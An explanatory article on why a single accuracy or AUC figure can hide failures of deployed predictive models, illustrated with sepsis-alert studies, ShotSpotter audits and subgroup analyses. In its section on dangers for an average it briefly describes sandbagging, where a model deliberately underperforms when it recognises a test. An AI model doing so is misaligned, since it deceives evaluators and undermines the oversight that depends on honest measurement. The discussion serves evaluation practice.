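# What a single accuracy figure hides about the safety of a deployed model

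## What does a reported accuracy figure measure, and what does it leave out?

A predictive model estimates something its users do not yet know, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a tumour is malignant, or whether a loud noise was a gunshot. Organisations that run such models check some of the outputs against what turned out to be true, and many report the result every month or quarter as one number. Often that number is accuracy, the share of checked cases in which the model's output was correct. People then read it as a sign that the model is working, and sometimes that it is safe.

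Banks compute such figures for models that predict which customers will default on a loan, and makers of medical devices report them to regulators and hospitals. AI developers publish them when they release a language model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives a "safe completion rate" for several kinds of difficult request. It also reports that the rate at which the model resists malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Researchers report them too. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, with a share above half, but not at the third, a conference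 on health.

### How people make the figure

To produce an accuracy figure, somebody has to choose the cases, obtain the true answers, set a threshold, score the outputs and average the scores over a reporting window. Any of these steps can change the figure even if the model stays the same.

An accuracy figure depends on which cases are tested. OpenAI built one of its test sets around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and the Astra card warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. The same model would presumably score higher on a random sample of ordinary conversations. Even when the questions are fixed, it is not entirely clear what the score describes. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the wider population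 of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for the test but not for the wider population.

The correct answers needed to measure accuracy can be harder to get than a system's outputs. New York's police use ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that alerts officers to suspected gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023, confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771. The police department objected that later evidence might confirm more of the alerts, but it does not collect the data that would show this. The share of alerts that were real could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the 771 were shootings.

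Sometimes a model's output influences the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, those patients will tend to do badly and the model will look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, and they show that a model can still score well after deployment while its use makes patients worse off.

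Most models produce a score or a probability, and the threshold is the value at which somebody acts on it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the same model would have a different accuracy at each.

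An accuracy figure also depends on the scoring formula. ShotSpotter's contract defines performance as the number of alerts sent, divided by that number plus the shootings the system missed or wrongly dismissed. False alarms raise the score, because every alert, true or false, is counted in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, which gives 78% against a target of 90%. Another 165 false alarms that month would have raised the figure to exactly 90% without the system detecting one more shooting. In the first half of 2023 the contractual rate rose above 90% in all five boroughs, while police confirmed between 8% and 13% of each month's alerts as shootings.

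Finally, averaging accuracy over time can hide a short period of poor performance. Suppose a model handles the same number of cases every week and is right 98% of the time for twelve weeks, then 59% of the time in the thirteenth. Its accuracy for the quarter is 95%.

### The basic measures, from one table

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous infection. These infections are the "events" the model is meant to flag.

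| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 480 | 560 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,420 | 9,440 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, meaning how common the event is among all cases, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. It flags 80 events and leaves 9,420 non-events unflagged, so its accuracy is 9,500 of 10,000, or 95%. Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, 9,420 of 9,900, or about 95%.

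Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real events. Here it is 80 of 560, or one in seven, because the base rate is low and 5% of the large healthy group is many more people than 80% of the small sick one. The base rate was much higher in the ADNEX data that Van Calster and colleagues analyse, where 49% of the 894 patients had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the model's specificity was only 64%, far lower than in the invented hospital, yet 72% of its flags were correct. For a doctor looking at a flagged patient, positive predictive value is more useful than sensitivity or specificity, since those two start from an outcome the doctor does not know yet.

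AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event, so random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The table contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. If the model gives only two scores, "flag" and "no flag", it ranks the infected patient higher in 753,600 pairs and lower in 9,600, and gives both patients the same score in 226,800. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of 0.88.

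Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the hospital's model gives every flagged patient a 14% chance of infection, it is well calibrated for that group, because one in seven of them is infected. If it gives them 50%, it is badly calibrated, although the AUC is the same. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold for surgery. ADNEX's actual miscalibration was smaller, with 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUC has a clear meaning and is a good measure of ranking, and they reasonably reject some researchers' claim that it is misleading when events are rare. They also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. *AI-enabled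 cardiovascular devices*, a guide to evidence for AI products in heart medicine, also calls for calibration measures alongside AUC, since a model that ranks patients well may give poor probabilities in a new setting.

### The model that never raises an alarm

Now replace the hospital's model with one that never flags anybody. It misses all 100 infections and is right about the 9,900 other patients, so its accuracy is 99%, four points better than the model that finds 80 infections. The arithmetic is plain once accuracy is split into its parts:

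accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

At a base rate of 1%, accuracy gives sensitivity a weight of 0.01 and specificity a weight of 0.99. A model that never raises an alarm has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 99%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that accuracy is an inadequate measure when events are rare and finding them matters more.

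In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 other tornadoes and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

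That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure, which is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of quiet periods for which he wrongly forecast one. Finley scores 0.52, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. (Similarly, a model that gives everyone the same score ties on every pair and gets an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.) But Peirce's measure equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it treats the two as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never true in medicine. Peirce may have seen this problem, since his short paper also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, quite possibly the first attempt to calculate what a forecast is worth.

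### Accuracy and expected harm

Formally, accuracy is an average of marks. Each case gets 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the average of the marks is the figure in the report. With two kinds of error, this is the same as

accuracy = 1 − P(miss) − P(false alarm)

where P is the share of all cases that end in that error. Expected harm multiplies each of these shares by what the error costs before adding them up:

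expected harm = P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

Harm here includes financial loss as well as injury and death. If each kind of error does one unit of harm, expected harm equals the error rate, and accuracy carries the same information. If one kind does more harm than the other, a more accurate model can have higher expected harm. Suppose a missed infection does 100 times as much harm as a needless test, and the hospital has a third model, Model B, which finds every infection but also raises 100 false alarms.

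| | Missed infections | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm | Harm per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-alarm model | 100 | 0 | 99% | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Hospital's model | 20 | 480 | 95% | 2,480 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 99% | 100 | 0.01 |

The never-alarm model and Model B have the same accuracy, but one does a hundred times as much harm as the other. That factor is the ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error. It is also the most by which the harm from models of equal accuracy can differ, because they make the same number of errors and the gap is widest when one makes only the more harmful kind and the other only the milder kind. If the worst error is a million times as harmful as the mildest, two models with the same accuracy can differ in harm by up to a factor of a million.

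The relative harm of the two errors also determines the best threshold. If missing an infection is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the probabilities are well calibrated, the hospital should flag anyone whose chance of infection is above about 1%. Maximising accuracy would require a threshold of 50%. Van Calster and colleagues encountered this conflict when they corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low. The correction improved calibration and raised sensitivity at the 10% threshold but lowered accuracy, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that it made the model worse.

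Flores and colleagues show that a formula weighting errors by their harm reduces to accuracy when a miss and a false alarm get equal weight. Choosing accuracy because nobody knows the true weights is therefore still a guess about them. It is a poor guess in their example of screening for prostate cancer, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They would accept accuracy where the two errors are about equally bad, the base rate is stable and the people affected agree on the trade-off, but they think these conditions are rare in practice.

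Expected harm is also a single number, so reporting one number is not itself the problem. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines expected harm as the average cost over all the cases tested, and notes that speech technology researchers have long used it to judge systems that verify who is speaking, including in periodic evaluations organised by NIST. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls it the most general and principled metric for models whose output is a decision. Accuracy may remain so popular partly because using expected harm requires someone to specify the costs, which means arguing over them with doctors, engineers or customers.

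Even when errors are weighted by harm, expected harm is still an average over the cases that somebody checked, so it can miss a rare but severe fault. Suppose the hospital's model has a fault that affects one patient in a million and does a million units of harm. That fault adds 1.00 to the expected harm per patient, as much as never raising an alarm, but there is a 99% chance that a check of 10,000 patients would include no one affected by it.

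### Three dangers for an average

A periodic accuracy figure may not reflect a rare catastrophic failure, which will probably not occur among the checked cases and, if it does, lowers accuracy no more than a trivial mistake would. The figure can also hide a change in the conditions of use, because it averages cases from before and after the change, and the true answers for the newest cases may not have arrived when the report is due. Finally, a model may perform differently on purpose when it is being tested, for instance by scoring below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The figure then describes only how the model behaves when it recognises a test, even if the average is calculated correctly.

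## Why can one model get a good score and a poor score on the same patients?

Researchers can test one model on one set of patients, make no mistakes, and still get very different scores. They have to decide what counts as a prediction, what counts as the event and which cases to leave out, and each choice changes the score. The sepsis models of Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical-records software, are probably the best-documented example.

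Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic's sepsis model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes, and an alert appears when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. The company released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. By Epic's own count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Published AUCs for the two versions range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94.

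### Version 1 and the doctors' own suspicions

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre and got 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

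In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference in scores to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan group used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh didn't call Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

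Timing mattered a great deal. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They assigned each hospitalisation the model's highest score up to a certain moment, then moved that moment earlier.

| Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
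|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row can't be used to judge an early warning, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The fall from the second row to the third points to label leakage, which means that information about the answer has got into the model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders go into the patient's record. Version 1 has antibiotics among its inputs, so the score rises. When the patient later meets the formal criteria, the model appears to have predicted sepsis in advance, although the doctor suspected it first. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met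 the criteria.

Leakage does not account for the whole fall. Any model has less data to use early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. Roughly speaking, then, more than half of the fall may come from the task being harder. Whatever the cause, Epic's model gave doctors a ranking of patients no better than chance before anybody had begun to act.

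A good AUC can also be exaggerated when others report it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a news release about this study, presents the 0.87 as meaning that the model could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time. An AUC describes how well a model ranks pairs of patients. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 79% of the sepsis cases, and five out of six flags were wrong.

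### Version 2 and the cases that drop out

Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 admissions and emergency visits in four health systems that had tuned the model and were using it for real alerts. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. These figures fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. At least at these hospitals, version 2 seems largely free of version 1's worst fault.

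To compare false alarms, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another. Positive predictive value was between 0.13 and 0.26, meaning that one in every four to eight flagged patients had sepsis.

The 60%, however, refers only to the cases that remained after exclusions. Version 2's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless the results of a standard blood count have come back, so Epic recommends discarding those early scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These were 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching at most about 54%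 of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's usable scores, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning should count the excluded patients as missed.

The test also misses patients with sepsis whose infection nobody suspected. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a common research definition, which they applied by looking for signs of organ damage together with orders for a culture and antibiotics. If doctors didn't suspect an infection, they didn't place those orders, and the patient was counted as not having sepsis. The figures then show neither the doctors' failure to spot the sepsis nor the model's. The alerts could also have prompted some of the orders that define a case, which would be a mild form of the self-fulfilling prophecy that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe. Wong and colleagues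 think this effect was small, because version 1 had already been raising alerts at all four sites and the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

### How taking the highest score changes the result

The widest spread for version 2 comes from hospitals around Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The model was running silently, so no alert could influence treatment. They evaluated its scores in three ways:

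- **Per patient.** Each sepsis patient counted once, with the highest score from the eight hours before onset. Every other patient counted once, with the highest score from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and a threshold of 25 gave six false alerts for every true one.
- **Per prediction.** Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over all the hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.
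- **Per prediction, with muting.** Many hospitals let staff silence a patient's alerts for a while after one has gone off. With an eight-hour silence the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

Two invented patients show how this can happen. Patient A develops sepsis at hour 22, and Patient B goes home without it soon after hour 8.

| Score at hour | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 | 12 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
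| Patient B | 26 | 5 | – | – | – |

Scored per patient, A gets 30, the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and B gets 26. There is one pair, it is in the right order, and the AUC is a perfect 1. Now score every prediction. A's 30 and 15 count as events, because sepsis followed within eight hours, and the other five scores count as non-events. Of the ten possible pairs, seven are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.70. (This pools all the hours, which is simpler than the Tufts calculation.)

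The per-patient method ignored two of A's scores. The 40, the highest score in the table, came ten hours before onset, too early to count as correct. The 15 was a low score only two hours before sepsis set in. To drop them, the researcher has to know when the sepsis began, which no clinician watching the scores could have known. Tuttle and colleagues add that the method treats the two kinds of patient unequally, because one is judged on eight hours and the other on a whole stay. They conclude that the resulting AUC does not correspond to any decision a clinician faces.

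Muting alerts makes the results worse. At a threshold of 25, the table contains three alerts, and only A's at hour 16 is correct. If each alert mutes any others for the next eight hours, A's false alarm at hour 12 suppresses the correct one, leaving no correct alerts. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that this happened at Tufts, because patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms earlier in their stay.

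Whether A's 40 was a false alarm depends on the horizon, meaning how soon sepsis must follow an alert for it to count as correct. With a twelve-hour horizon, the alert would have been correct. In the data of Wong and colleagues, extending the horizon from four hours to the rest of the stay raised positive predictive value from 0.02–0.04 to 0.13–0.26 but lowered the AUC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.72–0.83.

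A patient's highest score also depends on how many scores the patient has. Suppose a model produces random numbers, and each sepsis patient has 30 scores while everybody else has 20. A patient with sepsis and a patient without it have 50 scores between them, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest belongs to the sepsis patient 30 times in 50. The model therefore gets an AUC of 0.60, even though its scores are random. If sepsis patients have 20 scores and everybody else has 30, it gets 0.40.

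Tuttle and colleagues think that short stays made the model look better at Tufts, where half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, giving the model little time to assign them a high risk score. That is plausible, but a quarter of those patients stayed for more than 30 hours, which would make the model look worse.

In intensive care, the bias can make a model look worse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested other sepsis models on 40,132 intensive-care admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have more hours of scores than sepsis patients had before onset. When the researchers matched the two groups for hours of scores, the AUC calculated from each patient's highest score rose by 0.08. Taking the maximum can therefore raise or lower an AUC, and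 readers can't tell which it has done unless they know how long the patients stayed.

### What counts as sepsis, and in whom

No blood test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers rely on definitions that a computer can apply to records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of these definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The model was version 2, tuned to the group's own patients and running silently.

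| Definition | Main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The definition of sepsis affects the model's measured performance partly by deciding which patients count as cases, and the number of cases varies by a factor of about 2.5 across the three definitions. It also sets the time of onset, which determines which of the model's risk scores count as coming beforehand. A later onset gives the model more hours of data and may let in scores from after treatment began. SEP-1 has the latest onset and the highest AUC, but the three definitions also select different patients, so timing may not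 be the only reason. The best definition for the model also depends on the measure. Sepsis-3, on which Epic and the hospitals had trained the model, gives the highest share of correct flags.

The definition of sepsis can also affect whether a test detects leakage. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test of Kamran and colleagues by removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, and the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the culture or antibiotics, so there were few scores left to remove. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude that performance before clinicians recognised sepsis was not significantly worse. The findings of Wong and colleagues support that conclusion better, because they included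 lactate orders and the AUC barely changed.

The AUC depends as much on which patients are in the test as on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.92 for those visits and 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases. It is easy to tell a patient with sepsis from one with a sprained ankle, so a test that includes many patients with minor problems produces a high AUC. The four systems that Wong and colleagues studied fit this pattern. The median stay was about five hours at the two with the highest AUCs and about a day at the two with the lowest.

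*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes similar results for version 1 from nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, so a low AUC may simply mean that a hospital has sicker patients. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

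### The case for the better scores

Version 2 still performed better than version 1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure when Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background on the same encounters, with the same definition and exclusions. Version 1's AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive values were 0.07 to 0.14. An AUC that is hard to interpret on its own can still be good evidence that one model is better than another if everything else in the calculation stays the same.

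Per-patient scoring is also useful because it measures whether the model ever flags a patient before sepsis sets in. Kamran and colleagues used it because an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold, so a patient's highest score shows whether there was an alert. Do and colleagues prefer to score every prediction, but they accept the highest score as a useful summary if researchers match the lengths of stay and limit the window to roughly the last twelve hours before onset. Per-patient scoring suits a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watchlist, where one good flag is enough. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the per-prediction figure is closer to what the nurse will experience.

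Tufts may also be an unusually harsh test, because its hospitals used the general version of the model, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning it would have helped. The gap between the two methods was much smaller with tuned models. Scoring by prediction instead of by patient lowered the score by 0.24 at Tufts, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 in the four systems of Wong and colleagues, with a four-hour horizon, and 0.05 at Mass General Brigham, with an eight-hour horizon.

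Still, tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the untuned model did about as well per patient as the tuned ones. Part of the difference probably comes from how the AUC was calculated. Both sepsis and high scores were concentrated in the first hours of a stay at Tufts. Pooling all the hours lets that pattern raise the AUC, but Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour, comparing patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. They also started at hour two, so the model got no credit for sepsis that began before then. The model probably has no single true AUC, and they do not present 0.62 as one, acknowledging that per-prediction results depend on choices like these.

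### What has to accompany the number

Before anyone can read an AUC for a model like this, the report has to give the following:

- the version of the model, whether the hospital tuned it, and whether staff could see the alerts during the test;
- which patients the test covered, how long they stayed, and how many real cases the researchers excluded and why;
- the definition of the event and the moment at which it begins;
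- whether the unit is a patient or a prediction, with the window or horizon, and the rule for choosing a score if only one counts;
- whether scores from after the first sign of treatment count.

Reports of positive predictive value and sensitivity also need to state the threshold and any rule for muting alerts. Most of these details fit in a sentence or two. For instance, the 0.86 from Tufts is the AUC of the untuned version 2 for Sepsis-3, from a silent run at three hospitals from August to October 2024. It compares the highest score in the eight hours before onset with the highest score in the whole stay of patients who never developed sepsis, and it does not exclude scores from after treatment began.

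The scoring choices also have to stay the same from one quarterly report to the next. If Mass General Brigham had used the Adult Sepsis Event definition in one quarter and SEP-1 in the next, the model's AUC could have risen from 0.85 to 0.94 even though neither the model nor the kind of patients had changed.

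## How can a good average coexist with failure on particular groups of cases?

At Mass General Brigham, Epic's sepsis model did much better on emergency patients who went home than on those admitted to hospital. These two groups are slices, meaning subsets of cases that share a feature and that somebody scores separately. If every case belongs to exactly one slice, overall accuracy is the sum of each slice's share of the cases times its accuracy:

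overall accuracy = share₁ × accuracy₁ + share₂ × accuracy₂ + …

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and its accuracy on a group that makes up 1% of cases falls from 95% to 30%. Overall accuracy drops by 0.01 × 65, or 0.65 percentage points. If the organisation checks 1,000 cases a quarter, the standard error of its accuracy estimate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 points, so the drop looks like ordinary noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in overall accuracy, the organisation would need to check roughly 19,000 cases every quarter.

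Yet the sample of 1,000 probably already contains enough evidence. About ten of the cases come from the slice. If the model were still right 95% of the time there, it would get six or fewer of the ten right about once in a thousand quarters. If it were right only 30% of the time, that would happen in 99% of quarters. Someone only has to score those ten cases separately, but to do that they must know that the cases belong together.

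The formula also limits how bad a slice can be. With an overall accuracy of 95%, the model must be right at least half the time on a slice that holds 10% of the cases, but it could be wrong every time on one that holds 5% or less. (AUC doesn't split up like this, because the two patients in a pair may come from different slices.)

### Groups that nobody labelled

Often nobody has recorded which subgroup each case belongs to. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets on which a model may do worse. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

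The most worrying example in "Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, close to the published result. A radiologist then reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a treated one carries almost no further risk. The model therefore did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem, which the overall AUC of 0.87 did not show.

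Another model, for hip fractures, had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it caught 91.1% of cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of fractures that were hard to see. Of the roughly 12 fractures it missed, about 7 were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give four reasons why a model may fail on a hidden group: the group has few training examples, its labels are unreliable, its visual signs are subtle, or it lacks a misleading clue, such as the drain, that the model relies on. They tested the effect of having few examples on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell by 14 points on dolphins but by only 4 on the broad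 class of marine mammals.

In the full data set, accuracy on a narrow class could be more than 30 points below that of its broad class. To see how much of this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and scored the resulting random groups. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average. Most of the variance therefore reflected real differences between the narrow classes, but about a third would also appear between random groups. Any table of subgroup scores may include similar chance variation.

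### Looking for a failing slice

The simplest way to find these failures is to split the results by whatever attributes the records contain, such as age, sex, hospital or type of scanner. For a language model, the attributes might be the user's language or dialect and the subject of the question. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys studies in which models failed on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they could solve in standard English, or passed bar exams but invented answers about local statutes. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but an overall average wouldn't show whether they had.

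Recorded attributes are easy to use and understand, but they may not include the one that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have. In CXR-14, a radiologist had to add the labels for chest drains by hand.

People can also write tests for a weakness they suspect. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where it means checking a program's outputs without looking at its internal structure. Their method, CheckList, is a grid of abilities, such as handling negation or names, and three kinds of test:

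- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. A template such as "I didn't love the food" produces hundreds of them when the tester swaps in other verbs and nouns.
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the city in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, should not make a model rate it as more positive.

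In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences containing negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90% and 100% of the time. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark. BERT failed on 85% of these sentences and RoBERTa on 7%, a 78-point difference between models whose benchmark accuracies were only about two points apart.

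Invariance tests are also useful because testers don't need to know the right answer, only that it should not change. But behavioural tests measure accuracy on a group of cases without measuring how common that group is in real use. A company that finds a 90% failure rate on invented sentences still doesn't know how many of its customers write like that. The tests also cover only the weaknesses that somebody thought of.

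### Letting an algorithm search

When nobody knows what to suspect, an algorithm can look for patterns in the errors. Researchers call this slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model, trained on images and text together, turns each case into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar cases get similar numbers.
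2. **Slice.** A statistical model sorts the cases into groups whose members have similar embeddings and tend to share the same true label and the same prediction. One group might consist mostly of missed pneumothoraces that look alike.
3. **Describe.** The algorithm takes the average embedding of each group, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose own embedding fits best.

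In the second step the algorithm chooses the groups that maximise the sum, over all cases, of

log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding | slice j) × [P(true label | slice j) × P(prediction | slice j)]^γ

The number γ sets how much weight the algorithm gives to separating different kinds of error. When γ is zero, the algorithm groups cases by resemblance alone.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings in which they knew the weak slice in advance. Domino found it in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They warn that such a tool could give users a false sense of security, which seems right, since Domino missed almost two thirds of the known weak slices. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report better results on several benchmarks, but their method works only for models that first predict concepts people can understand, such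 as "dark skin", and then derive the answer from those concepts. They also note that some of the slices it finds reflect noise.

Someone then has to interpret each discovered slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed slices of photographs to 15 people, asked them to describe where the model was failing, and tested 180 of these descriptions on other photographs. People were right more often with discovered slices than with a random sample of errors. But they often interpreted the same slice differently, and a description that fitted more of the photographs in a slice was no more likely to be correct.

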